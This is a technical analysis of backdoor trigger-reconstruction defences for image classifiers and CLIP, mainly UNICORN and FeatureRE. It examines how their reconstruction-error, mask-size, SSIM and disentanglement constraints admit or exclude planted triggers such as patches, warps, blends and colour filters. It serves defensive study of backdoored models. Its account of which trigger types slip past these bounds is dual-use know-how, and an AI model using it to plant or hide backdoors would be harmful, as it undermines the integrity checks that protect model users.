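| Reading of ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ for a CIFAR-10 image | Typical change per colour value at α = 0.01, on a scale of 0 to 255 |
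|---|---|
| Square root of the summed squared differences | 0.05 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2.6 |
| Mean squared difference | 25.5 |

Under the strictest reading, the round trip is effectively exact. The other two readings allow errors large enough to include a trigger. Rounding to 32 levels changes colour values by about 2 on average, so under the mean absolute reading P and Q could perform the quantization with an empty mask. Hirano and Takemoto's 5% perturbation, which fools clean CIFAR-10 networks, changes each value by about 7 and would fit under the mean squared reading. In Wang, Mei and colleagues' tests, varying α between 0.005 and 0.1 made only a moderate difference.

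The learned transformation helps the search find triggers that work. On the CIFAR-10 models where Neural Cleanse achieved success rates between 55.83% and 92.40%, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked on 94.57% to 99.95% of new images. Part of this gain comes from the disentanglement constraint, which requires the activations caused by the trigger to determine the prediction regardless of the rest of the image. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added this constraint to Neural Cleanse for one colour filter, Instagram's 1977, the success rate rose from 63.63% to 70.35%, still far below UNICORN's 96.54%. They conclude that the pixel-space formula itself was the obstacle.

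### What a small reconstruction error leaves open

The search measures reconstruction error on unmodified images. When it applies a trigger, however, Q receives the altered representation z = (1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t. The triangle inequality splits the resulting change in the image into two parts:

‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ‖Q(z) − Q(P(x))‖ + ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖.

The threshold α limits only the last term. The other term depends on how much Q's output changes when its input changes. If Q never enlarges a difference by more than a factor L, known as its Lipschitz constant, this term is at most L‖m ⊙ (t − P(x))‖. UNICORN does not limit L. For example, if P divides every value by 1,000 and Q multiplies it by 1,000, the reconstruction error is zero, but adding 0.001 to one entry of the representation turns a black pixel white.

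Networks trained to translate an image and then accurately recover the original can become this sensitive in practice. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of networks, one that turns aerial photographs into street maps and one that does the reverse. Training penalized the difference between each image and its reconstruction, and also required the intermediate images to look like real maps or photographs.

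The reconstructed photographs were suspiciously accurate. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the second network restored the dots perfectly. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found a faint high-frequency signal that carried the missing detail. Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of 3/256, about three brightness levels, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any stronger noise. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which varied only gradually across the map, did little harm.

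Chu and colleagues could also choose a photograph, start from virtually any map, and use gradient descent to change the map invisibly so that the second network turned it into that photograph. This is troubling for a trigger search because a pair of networks can have a small reconstruction error on ordinary images even when a slight change to the intermediate representation produces a completely different picture.

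The comparison with UNICORN is limited because UNICORN does not require P(x) to look like anything in particular. A map has no visible place for the dots on a roof, so the translation networks could preserve them only by hiding them, whereas P can keep such details without hiding them. A low reconstruction error still shows only that Q can recover x from P(x), not that any entry of P(x) corresponds to a colour, a shape or another property that a person could name. The defender may therefore learn little about what the attacker did from a mask over these entries.

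### How much the definition admits

Even an exact inverse rules out very little. Let T be any change that adds a trigger to clean images. Suppose that T never turns two clean images into the same image and that none of the triggered images is itself a clean image. A suitable φ can then store a description of the original image together with a single number that records whether the trigger is present:

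φ(x) = (x, 0) and φ(T(x)) = (x, 1).

The trigger's mask covers the last coordinate, and its pattern sets that coordinate to 1. Converting (x, 1) back gives T(x). The mask covers only this one coordinate, however drastic or complicated T is.

This φ doesn't need a larger representation either. Two colour values a and b are whole numbers between 0 and 255, so one coordinate can hold both as 256a + b, which frees the other for the switch. The switch can be set to 2 for images that are neither clean nor triggered.

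The condition that triggered images never coincide with clean ones is needed because overwriting a coordinate twice has the same effect as overwriting it once. If T darkens photographs slightly, it might turn one clean photograph into another. The second photograph would then already have a 1 in its last coordinate, so the formula would leave it unchanged instead of darkening it. Such pairs are rare among real photographs, so the condition excludes little in practice.

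The warp and the colour filter fit this scheme, but so does almost any universal perturbation that fools a clean model. Even replacing every cat image with a photograph of a ship fits, provided that each cat image maps to a slightly different photograph. A limit on mask size cannot exclude any of these changes if φ can encode it in a single coordinate.

UNICORN's networks have even more freedom. The search applies P only to unmodified images, so P never has to recognize a triggered one. P could copy the image and set one entry to zero. If the entry stayed zero, Q could fill in the missing colour value from its neighbours and return the image, but if the pattern set the entry to 1, Q could apply a change T. The reconstruction error would be close to zero, and T would not have to satisfy either of the two conditions above, though it would still have to meet UNICORN's other constraints, including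 a minimum similarity between the original and altered images.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, use an explicitly one-way generator G, with no input mask or inverse. They limit the visible change directly by requiring ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ, a bound that α does not provide.

UNICORN's training may not find such extreme solutions. When Wang, Mei and colleagues reduced the budget from 10% to 1%, the internal activations produced by the reconstructed trigger matched those produced by the planted one much less closely. If the search could easily find a solution in which one entry switches on the whole trigger, the smaller budget should have made little difference.

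A broader family of input changes also contains more triggers that work on clean models. Tao, Wang and colleagues found natural counterparts to most of the 20 kinds of planted backdoor they studied, and each of their 56 clean models had at least one natural backdoor. Some of these triggers have no fixed pattern. In one clean ImageNet network, a fixed function that computed a different pattern and position for each image made the network classify every cat in the sample as a bird.

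### Limits set by the networks

The φ in the switch argument can be any invertible function, whereas P and Q must be functions that a particular kind of network can compute. A neural ODE, for example, transforms its input by moving points along continuous paths that never cross. On a line, it cannot turn every x into −x, because positive and negative points would have to pass each other. That function is continuous and has an exact inverse, so the restriction goes well beyond continuity and invertibility, as *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (2019) points out.

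A switch coordinate needs the clean images on one side of a flat boundary and the triggered images on the other. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) proves that a neural ODE cannot separate a ball from a shell around it, because it can stretch and squeeze the space but cannot tear it. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) gives a similar result for two interlocking rings in three dimensions. The linking number counts how often one ring winds through the other. These rings have a linking number of 1 or −1, but a flat boundary can separate two rings only if their linking number is 0. Continuous maps with a continuous inverse preserve this number up to its sign, so no such map could create the switch if clean images lay on one ring and triggered images on the other.

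These obstacles probably do not matter much for images. Ren and Lim show that a network can unlink the rings if it has room for additional dimensions, and the inner layers of a U-Net normally have many more channels than the three of a colour image. Linking also depends on dimension. The linking number applies to two sets only if their dimensions add up to one less than the dimension of the space, or 3,071 for CIFAR-10, but researchers usually assume that natural images lie near a set with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels.

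Training is likely to be the tighter limit. The search has to find P and Q by gradient descent on about 100 images, and the resulting trigger must also work on other images. A transformation that sorted those 100 images by an arbitrary rule would fail on the others. Convolutional networks more easily learn smooth changes that affect all images in a similar way, such as colour filters and warps. However, many universal perturbations are also of this kind, so ease of learning does not distinguish the planted trigger from them.

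### Exactly invertible networks and fixed transforms

Some networks have an exact inverse by design, which would make the threshold α unnecessary. An additive coupling block, for example, splits its input into two parts, leaves the first unchanged and adds a function of it to the second. The inverse computes the same function and subtracts it. With such a network, P would have to map every triggered image back to its altered representation. This would rule out the one-way solution above but not the switch, as long as the network could represent it.

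No trigger reconstruction method appears to use these networks, and their inverses are less dependable in practice than in theory. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) tests Glow, an invertible image network that multiplies some values as well as adding to them. Inverting a multiplication by 0.1 means multiplying by 10, so inverting ten such layers in a row enlarges a rounding error ten billion times.

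Behrmann and colleagues found that a Glow network trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with an average error of only 0.00006. The error was always infinite for images of random noise, and it was infinite for about 25% of photographs from a dataset of places. A second design, Residual Flow, never had infinite error, although its average error on CIFAR-10 was larger (0.029). These tests used unusual images rather than altered representations, but a trigger search also applies the inverse to data unlike the data on which it has been checked.

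Fixed transforms avoid these failures. With the usual scaling, the discrete cosine transform preserves distances, so a change to the coefficients has the same Euclidean norm as the resulting change to the pixels. Limiting the coefficient change therefore limits the pixel change, apart from clipping. The sinusoidal trigger involves at most 32 of the 1,024 coefficients, because its stripes are the same in every row of the image. A warp has no such compact form, because the change it makes depends on the image. Zeng and colleagues used the transform to detect triggered images, with an average detection rate of 98.5%, but not to reconstruct triggers.

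Choosing a narrower family of changes also restricts the search. ABS, an earlier reconstruction method, represents a colour filter as one linear transformation. According to *BEAGLE*, this works for the Nashville filter, which changes the values in a channel linearly, but the trigger ABS reconstructed for a warping backdoor succeeded on only 20% of images.

*BEAGLE* computes each new pixel value as a weighted sum of the 3×3 block of old values around it, plus a constant. The weights can differ from pixel to pixel, but a penalty keeps neighbouring sets of weights similar. The transformation needs 30,720 parameters for a 32×32 colour image, whereas a U-Net typically has millions. It can express both a linear filter and a slight warp, and the search needs no inverse function. However, the method starts differently, by learning what an attack looks like from about ten images that already carry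 the trigger.

*InverTune* (2025), a defence for models that match images with text, returns to a mask and pattern in pixel space and describes them as able to reconstruct even global transformations. This is possible in the functional sense, because a fixed pattern may activate a backdoor that the attacker planted with a filter or a warp, but the pattern cannot make the same change to the input, as the two-pixel example shows. Xu and colleagues argue, by contrast, that any fixed mask-and-pattern form can be inaccurate, even in a hidden representation. For an attack that gives every image its own trigger, they plotted the internal features of planted and reconstructed examples, and the features of UNICORN's reconstructions fell in clearly different places from the attacker's. The plot is weak evidence about distances because it compresses many dimensions into two and covers only one attack,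 but UNICORN's constraints do not rule out such a gap.

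## Structural similarity and other bounds on visible change

In a learned representation, neither the mask-size budget nor the limit on reconstruction error restricts how much a trigger visibly changes an image. UNICORN therefore also compares the altered image x̃ directly with the original x and requires

SSIM(x̃, x) > γ, with γ = 0.85 by default.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) scores how alike two images are in local brightness, contrast and structure. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) proposed it in *Image Quality Assessment* to predict how people would rate the quality of a distorted picture.

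### How the index works

The calculation starts with a small window at the same position in both images. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the pixel values in the original window, μ̃ and σ̃² those in the altered window, and s the covariance between the two. The score for this window is

SSIM = (2μμ̃ + C₁)(2s + C₂) / ((μ² + μ̃² + C₁)(σ² + σ̃² + C₂)).

The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the score stable in very dark or flat windows, where the denominator would otherwise be close to zero. If pixel values have a range R, then C₁ = (0.01R)² and C₂ = (0.03R)². For pixel values from 0 to 1, C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009.

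The terms with μ compare brightness. The other terms compare contrast and structure together, so the score falls if the altered window differs from the original in contrast or if its light and dark areas no longer line up with the original's. Identical windows score 1, and a window with light and dark reversed can score below 0.

Suppose the original window has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. Three different changes give these results:

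| Change | New mean | New variance | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to every pixel | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Add independent noise of variance 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Halve the contrast | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

If the whole image looked like this window, only the first two changes would satisfy UNICORN's bound. The mean squared difference between the original and altered pixels is 0.01 in all three cases, so a limit on squared error would allow all three or none.

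The score also depends on the original image. In a smoother window with a variance of 0.0025, such as part of a cloudy sky, the same noise lowers the score to 0.37. Wang, Bovik and colleagues designed the score this way because people notice a change in contrast less where the contrast is already high.

The structural similarity score for a whole image is the equally weighted average of the scores from an 11×11 window moved across it one pixel at a time. Within each window, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels gives pixels near the centre more weight than those at the edge.

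### The same patch in the corner and in the centre

An 11×11 window fits into a 32×32 image in 22 × 22 = 484 positions. A 3×3 patch in the corner overlaps only 9 of these windows, while a patch in the centre overlaps 169. Even if all 9 windows scored 0, the image would average 0.98. The central patch violates the bound if its 169 windows average less than about 0.57.

The Gaussian weights make the difference larger. The corner patch always lies at the edge of a window, and it gets only about 0.2% of the weight even in the window that contains all of it. On a plain mid-grey image, a pure yellow patch in the corner leaves the score above 0.99, but the same patch in the centre lowers it to about 0.82, which fails. On a textured background with a variance of 0.04, the central patch scores about 0.96 and passes.

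Some programs pad the image so that a window can be centred on every pixel. This gives 1,024 windows. The corner patch touches 64 of them, and the central patch still touches 169. The central patch on plain grey then scores about 0.91 and passes. Wang, Mei and colleagues do not specify the window layout for UNICORN, although the layout can determine whether a trigger is acceptable. Their yellow patch is in a corner, where the bound hardly restricts the search under either layout.

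Wang, Bovik and colleagues calculated SSIM from brightness alone in their tests and warned that this might not be enough for colour images in general. A trigger that changes a pixel's hue but not its brightness would get a perfect score of 1 on this measure.

### SSIM in trigger searches

In 2019, before UNICORN, the reconstruction method ABS subtracted a weighted SSIM score from its loss because a search for filter-like triggers could otherwise change the image substantially. ABS used the same loss for patches. The SSIM term rewarded similarity but set no minimum, so a large enough improvement in another part of the loss could outweigh a drop in similarity.

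UNICORN's threshold excludes the useless solution that replaces every image with a photograph of a ship. The light and dark areas of two unrelated photographs rarely line up, so the covariance in most windows is close to zero, as is the structural similarity score. The threshold also excludes less extreme versions, such as covering most of a cat image with a ship.

To show the effect of the threshold, Wang, Mei and colleagues ran the search with and without it and printed examples of the altered images. The main content of the image became hard to recognize without the threshold, whereas the images produced with it looked close to those carrying the planted trigger. The comparison consists of a few pictures, with no similarity scores or viewer ratings. It supports the need for some limit on visible change, but it does not show that SSIM is the best measure or that 0.85 is the right value.

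### Scores of known triggers

If a planted trigger scores below 0.85, a search that enforces the bound cannot return it. Several studies of backdoor attacks report SSIM scores for planted triggers, although their settings were not chosen to match UNICORN's. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* covers CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. Chen (2024), in *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature*, compares 1,000 images per dataset. *3S-Attack* (2025) includes colour quantization, and *Backdoor Attacks against Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks* (2024) includes a colour shift on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last paper reports the highest similarity at which each attack succeeded, so its scores favour the attacker.

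| Source and dataset | Patch | Blended picture | Sinusoidal signal | Warp | Quantization | Colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, CIFAR-10 | 0.942 | 0.495 | – | 0.943 | – | – |
| Chen, CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.904 | 0.975 | – | – |
| *3S-Attack*, CIFAR-10 | – | – | – | 0.774 | 0.923 | – |
| *Hybrid Classical-Quantum Neural Networks*, Imagenette | 0.999 | 0.916 | – | 0.917 | – | 0.928 |

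Blended pictures are the triggers most likely to violate the bound. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, a Hello Kitty picture blended in at 20% strength leaves structural similarity far below the 0.85 bound on CIFAR-10 and still reaches only 0.751 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 64×64 photographs. Chen's blended picture narrowly meets the bound on CIFAR-10 but reaches only 0.810 on ImageNet.

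The formula helps explain this variation. A 20% blend reduces the original contrast by a fifth and adds the outlines of the second picture. If that picture has a variance of 0.04 and the same brightness as the original, a window of the original that also has a variance of 0.04 scores 0.95, but a smooth window with a variance of 0.0025 scores 0.74. The same trigger can therefore pass on a photograph of a forest and fail on one of a plane in the sky.

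The sinusoidal signal's structural similarity score depends on the background in the same way, and is higher in busier windows and lower in smoother ones. A signal with a height of 20 brightness levels scores 0.85 when the original pixels in a window have a standard deviation of about 23 levels. Chen's average of 0.904 suggests that a typical CIFAR-10 image has enough texture to reach 0.85.

The two extreme scores for the warp, 0.774 and 0.975, probably reflect different ways of calculating SSIM. *3S-Attack* reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of squared error, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 66 on the 0–255 scale. Chen reports an error of 71, so the two warps changed the pixels by nearly the same amount. Equal squared errors can produce different SSIM scores, but a gap this large is surprising for the same type of distortion on the same dataset.

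*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports a structural similarity of 0.942 for a 3×3 white square in the corner of the image. With unpadded 11×11 windows, the score could not fall below 0.963, even if all nine affected windows had the lowest possible score of −1, so the reported value must come from a different layout or different settings. A threshold of 0.85 therefore can't be interpreted unless a paper also states how it calculates the index.

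Quantization at UNICORN's depth of five bits should easily pass the SSIM bound. Rounding errors of up to about 4 levels have a variance of about 0.00009 on the 0–1 scale, so even a flat window with independent errors would have an SSIM of about 0.91. The attack in *3S-Attack* appears to change pixels much more. Its signal-to-noise ratio implies a typical change of about 25 levels, though its SSIM is still 0.923.

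None of the four studies includes the Instagram filters that UNICORN uses, and the colour shift is only an approximate substitute. For a filter that multiplies every pixel value by the same number k, brightness and contrast change together, and the score is close to (2k / (1 + k²))². The score falls to 0.85 at k ≈ 0.66, so the bound allows a filter to darken an image by about a third. A filter that leaves brightness unchanged can reduce contrast to about 56% of its original value before the score drops below the bound. Real filters treat the three colour channels differently, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much change the bound allows.

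The input-aware attack, in which a network generates a different trigger for every image, is at the other extreme. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports a structural similarity of 0.014 for it on CIFAR-10. A search restricted to similarities of at least 0.85 could not find these triggers, only some other way to activate the backdoor.

### A limit on squared error

Before UNICORN, the same researchers used squared error to limit visible change. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, introduced FeatureRE, which represents the trigger as a U-Net F that takes an image and returns an altered one. F has no inverse, and the search uses no mask or pattern on the input side. The limit is

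‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁, with τ₁ = 0.15,

where the left side is the mean squared error.

FeatureRE places its mask and pattern inside the classifier instead. It splits the classifier at the last convolutional layer into a first part A, which turns an image into internal activations, and a second part B, which turns those activations into a label. The search calculates A(F(x)) for the clean images and averages the activations under a mask m to get a pattern t. It then inserts this pattern into the activations of unaltered images and adjusts F and m until B returns the candidate label. Two further limits keep the mask to 5% of the activations and keep the masked activations nearly the same for all altered images. The limit τ₁ is meant to keep F(x) visually close to x, since the limits inside the classifier do not.

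The limit τ₁ = 0.15 applies to normalized pixel values. FeatureRE subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 for CIFAR-10 on the 0–1 scale. In ordinary units, the limit is therefore about 0.15 × 0.2² = 0.006, or about 390 on the squared 0–255 scale, which permits a typical change of 20 levels per value. For MNIST, whose standard deviation is about 0.31, the same τ₁ permits about 30 levels.

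Chen measured the mean squared error of four planted triggers on CIFAR-10: 71 for the warp, 189 for the patch, 200 for the sinusoidal signal and 367 for the blended picture. All four are within the limit, though the blended picture only narrowly. On ImageNet photographs, where τ₁ corresponds to about 500, Chen's blended picture has an error of 755 and would exceed the limit.

The squared-error limit also restricts patch size. On a mid-grey 32×32 image, it permits about 24 pure yellow pixels, slightly fewer than the 25 in a 5×5 square. A larger patch would have to be fainter or closer to the background colour. A mask-size budget of 10% in pixel space would permit 102 pixels of any colour.

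Neither the SSIM bound nor the squared-error bound is always stricter, and they differ most on colour filters. A filter that darkens an image by a quarter scores about 0.92 on SSIM and passes UNICORN's bound easily. On an image with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, its mean squared error is about 1,200, three times FeatureRE's limit. That limit permits darkening the image by only about 14%. However, noise that just satisfies FeatureRE's limit scores only about 0.49 on SSIM in a smooth window with a variance of 0.0025.

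Both bounds allow universal perturbations. Hirano and Takemoto's 5% perturbation for CIFAR-10 has a mean squared error of only about 50, and it would score above 0.85 on SSIM wherever the local standard deviation exceeds about 10 levels. FeatureRE therefore adds a separate test to distinguish planted backdoors from universal perturbations.

### A limit on every pixel

A defender can also limit the largest change to any single value. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, do this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after an outside company has adapted it to a customer's task. For each candidate label, the search looks for one array δ to add to every image, subject to

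‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255.

The symbol on the left denotes the largest absolute entry of δ. After each optimization step, the program clips every entry to between −4/255 and 4/255, so the limit always holds exactly. The limit is the same whatever the image contains and wherever the change occurs.

Jindal and colleagues chose this limit because their main target, the BadCLIP attack, plants a faint trigger that covers the whole image. BadCLIP limits its trigger to 4/255, so the search covers exactly the range the attacker used. They argue that methods which penalize mask size tend to push a few pixels to extreme values and so cannot reconstruct such a trigger.

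Under the mask formula, changing a mid-grey pixel by 4 levels with a black or white pattern requires a mask entry of about 0.03. Covering all 224×224 pixels of a CLIP image this way gives a mask norm of about 1,600, the same as a solid 40×40 square. If a smaller square can also produce the label, a penalty on the norm will favour that square over the planted trigger.

The per-pixel limit has the opposite weakness and excludes most of the triggers in the earlier sections. For CIFAR-10, the three bounds compare as follows:

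| Planted trigger | SSIM above 0.85 | Mean squared error up to about 390 | No value changed by more than 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | Admits it in the corner | Admits it | Excludes it |
| Blended picture | Depends on the picture, its strength and the calculation | Admits it narrowly | Excludes it |
| Sinusoidal signal | Admits it on most images | Admits it | Excludes it |
| Warp | Admits it in most measurements | Admits it | Excludes it |
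| Five-bit quantization | Admits it | Admits it | Borderline before dithering |
| Darkening by a quarter | Admits it | Excludes it | Excludes it |

The last column gives only the size of the change. CLIP-Inspector adds the same array to every image, so it could not reproduce a warp, a filter or quantization exactly even under a looser limit. Jindal and colleagues also test it on blended and warped triggers, where it can succeed only by finding a different change that activates the backdoor.

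A limit of 4 levels on each entry of δ is usually stricter than UNICORN's SSIM bound. If every entry is at the limit and δ is uncorrelated with the image, SSIM stays above 0.85 wherever the image's local standard deviation exceeds about 4 levels, as it does in all but the smoothest parts of a photograph. Even under this limit, the search can find universal perturbations.

### How well SSIM matches human judgement

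The original evidence for SSIM comes from a study in which Wang, Bovik and colleagues compressed 29 colour photographs to different degrees with JPEG and JPEG2000, producing 344 images. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated each image on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". SSIM predicted the average ratings better than squared error and two other models on every criterion the study used.

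These ratings measure quality, whereas an attacker wants people not to notice the trigger. Wang, Bovik and colleagues point out that a change can be clearly visible without being objectionable. They illustrate this with five altered versions of one photograph of a boat, all with a mean squared error of about 210. The JPEG version has a structural similarity score of 0.695, and the uniformly brightened or darkened one scores 0.990. A version with stretched contrast scores 0.917 and would pass UNICORN's bound, although the difference from the original is easy to see.

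Chen's comparison of triggers on ImageNet has a similar result. Chen judged the sinusoidal signal (SSIM 0.920) easy to distinguish from a clean image and the warp (SSIM 0.944) imperceptible, but no threshold near 0.85 separates the two. Chen made these judgements by inspecting example images, which is weaker evidence than a controlled test with viewers.

Image size is another reason for caution. The photographs in the 2004 study were typically 768×512 pixels, and the researchers halved each dimension before calculating SSIM, so an 11×11 window covered about 0.1% of the picture. On CIFAR-10 the same window covers 12%, enough to include a cat's whole head, which makes the index much less local than in the study that supports it. The windows are also weighted equally, regardless of where people look. Wang, Bovik and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important regions, but they did not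 do so in their tests.

A trigger search is a harder test of a similarity measure than compression because it looks for changes that satisfy the measure. Wang, Bovik and colleagues took a noisy image with a mean squared error of 2,500 and used gradients to raise its SSIM score while keeping the error constant. The score rose from 0.302 to 0.934, although the pixels still typically differed from the original by 50 levels. The image's local structure was well preserved, so the high score was reasonable as a measure of quality. As a limit on visible change, however, SSIM permits far more than the faint triggers that attackers often use.

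Other measures correct some of these weaknesses. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) uses a score that aligns the two images with a perspective transformation before calculating SSIM, so it does not penalize an image merely for showing the same scene from a slightly different angle. The alignment would not fully undo a warp that bends parts of the image in different directions.

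LPIPS compares the internal activations that two images produce in a trained neural network, and 0 means no difference. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as better than SSIM at measuring perceived similarity, particularly for texture and style. But *I2I Backdoor* (2024), which studies networks that turn one image into another, suggests that LPIPS may be less sensitive to local changes without meaning, such as a small patch. Patches have the lowest LPIPS distances of all the paper's triggers on every dataset, between 0.004 and 0.007, while colour filters range from 0.020 to 0.046.

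The choice of measure can therefore reverse a decision about the same trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports almost equal LPIPS distances from the original on CIFAR-10 for the blended picture (0.019) and the patch (0.018), but SSIM scores of 0.495 and 0.942. Chen also used LPIPS, but with a different underlying network, and found the blended picture about three times as far from the original as the patch.

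## Enforcing the constraints together

UNICORN has to meet its limits on reconstruction error, mask size and structural similarity in a single search. It also adds a fourth constraint, which applies to the classifier's internal activations. For a candidate label y, the problem is

minimize, over P, Q, m, t and m′, the average of L(M(x̃), y) for x in X,

subject to

- ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ < 0.01
- |m| below 10% of the representation
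- SSIM(x̃, x) > 0.85
- the disentanglement constraint, which uses the extra mask m′.

### The disentanglement constraint

The three limits on the input still allow many changes that have nothing to do with a backdoor. To exclude them, Wang, Mei and colleagues rely on a property they expect every successful backdoor to have. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model predicts the target label whether the image shows a cat, a truck or a bird. The activations that respond to the trigger must therefore be able to determine the prediction regardless of the values of the other activations.

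The search tests this by mixing activations from two images. Like FeatureRE, UNICORN splits the classifier at the last convolutional layer into parts A (image to activations) and B (activations to label). In ResNet18, a widely used network design, A produces 8,192 activations for a CIFAR-10 image. The activation mask m′ marks the ones attributed to the trigger and may cover at most 10% of them, or 819. Suppose x̃ is a cat image with the reconstructed trigger and r is an unaltered image of a truck. The search keeps the masked activations of the cat image and takes the rest from the truck image:

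a = m′ ⊙ A(x̃) + (1 − m′) ⊙ A(r).

If the candidate label is "ship", B should still return "ship" for this mixture. The disentanglement loss is

L_dis = L(B(a), y) + |m′|,

and the constraint holds when the first term is below δ = 0.5. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a value of 0.5 for one image means that the model gives "ship" a probability of about 61%.

In ResNet18, B averages each of 512 channels over the image and computes every label's score as a weighted sum of those averages, so the masked and unmasked activations contribute separately to the score. If the truck's activations put "truck" 9 points ahead of "ship", the masked ones must put "ship" more than 9 points ahead of "truck". A change that shifts thousands of activations slightly towards "ship" may fool the model on the original image but fail this test, because the mixture keeps at most a tenth of them. A universal perturbation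 that strongly increases a few activations could still pass, even in a clean model.

The limit on m′ is essential because if m′ covered every activation, the mixture would be identical to A(x̃), and any trigger that worked would pass. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure with a mask meant to select the activations that a model needs for correct classification. In a network with a patch backdoor, this mask covered 28% of the activations with a penalty on its size and 98% without one.

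Wang, Mei and colleagues checked their assumption on a ResNet18 network with a planted patch. They kept the activations associated with the trigger and replaced the rest with those from 100 random clean images. The network still predicted the target label 95.32% of the time. This supports the assumption for patches, but they did not report the same check for warps or filters. They also considered another known sign of backdoors, a shortcut in the pattern of connections between neurons. Extracting it took 373 seconds per model, compared with 0.36 seconds for the disentanglement loss. The search would have had to repeat the extraction at every step.

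### One step of the search

Gradient descent needs a single number to reduce, so UNICORN turns the constraints into penalties:

loss = L(M(x̃), y) + w₁‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ + w₂|m| − w₃ SSIM(x̃, x) + w₄ L_dis.

The SSIM term has a minus sign because a higher score is better. Each weight is 0 while its constraint holds. When a constraint fails, its weight switches to 200 for reconstruction error (w₁), 10 for mask size (w₂), 10 for SSIM (w₃) or 1 for disentanglement (w₄).

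In each step, P converts a batch of clean images into the learned representation. The mask and pattern overwrite part of it, and Q converts the result back into altered images. Q also converts the unmodified representation, which gives the reconstruction error. The classifier processes the altered images, and B separately processes the mixed activations. The program compares each measurement with its limit, sets the four weights and computes the gradient of the loss. It then adjusts P, Q, m, t and m′ slightly and leaves the classifier fixed.

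The table shows a search for "ship" at two points a few steps apart. The values are invented, and the size of each of the two masks is given as a share of the entries it could cover.

| Quantity | Limit | Earlier value | Weight | Added to loss | Later value | Weight | Added to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | none | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Reconstruction error | below 0.01 | 0.008 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 200 | 2.40 |
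| Mask size | below 0.10 | 0.12 | 10 | 1.20 | 0.097 | 0 | 0 |
| SSIM | above 0.85 | 0.82 | 10 | −8.20 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Disentanglement loss (mixture + size of m′) | mixture below 0.5 | 0.70 + 0.08 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.55 + 0.08 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Total | | | | −5.32 | | | 3.83 |

At the earlier step, the mask is too large, the altered images differ too much from the originals, and the mixture test fails. The penalties shrink the mask and push the other variables towards values that make the altered images more like the originals. The reconstruction error has a weight of 0, so it drifts above 0.01, and the later step has to penalize it.

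The total loss rises from −5.32 to 3.83 even though everything except the reconstruction error has improved. Most of the increase comes from the SSIM term, which goes from −8.20 to zero once the constraint holds. The total is therefore a poor measure of progress and cannot be used to compare two triggers.

Wang, Mei and colleagues plotted the five loss components separately for one search, on a model with the 1977 filter, and describe them as falling smoothly. They also argue that optimizing so many components together is feasible because some attackers already train an image-generating network and a backdoored classifier at the same time. According to the US programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the output of a backdoored model often changes slowly around images that carry the trigger, which makes such triggers easier to find. This may help explain why gradient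 searches succeed.

The weights make sense only if the terms they multiply are on a particular scale. If |m| were the plain sum of 3,072 entries instead of a share, the earlier mask would add about 3,700 to the loss and far outweigh every other term. Wang, Mei and colleagues do not specify the scale, so anyone reimplementing the method from the formula would have to work it out.

### What the switching rule leaves free

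A mask that covers 10.1% of the representation receives the full penalty, and one that covers 9.9% receives none. If a larger mask lowers the classification loss, the search can keep crossing the limit. The trigger at the last step may then slightly violate a limit, whereas CLIP-Inspector enforces its limit exactly by clipping.

RUSSS's *FeatureRE* (2022), the program for the same researchers' earlier method, allows for such violations. It adds a penalty only when a limit is exceeded, and ranks its attempts by a score that combines the success rate with the relative size of any excess. All else equal, a trigger that works on 95% of images and exceeds one limit by 3% ranks above one that works on 90% and exceeds none. The program updates its image-altering network and its activation mask separately, with a learning rate 100 times higher for the mask, and trains the network alone for the first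 100 passes through the data. UNICORN's loss has no separate term for the limit on m′, and as written it gives m′ no gradient while the mixture test succeeds.

Xu, Huang and colleagues use a stricter switch for their one-way generator. Whenever an altered image is too far from the original, they suspend the search for backdoor features and reduce only the distance. UNICORN keeps the classification loss active throughout, so its optimizer has to balance that loss against any violated constraint.

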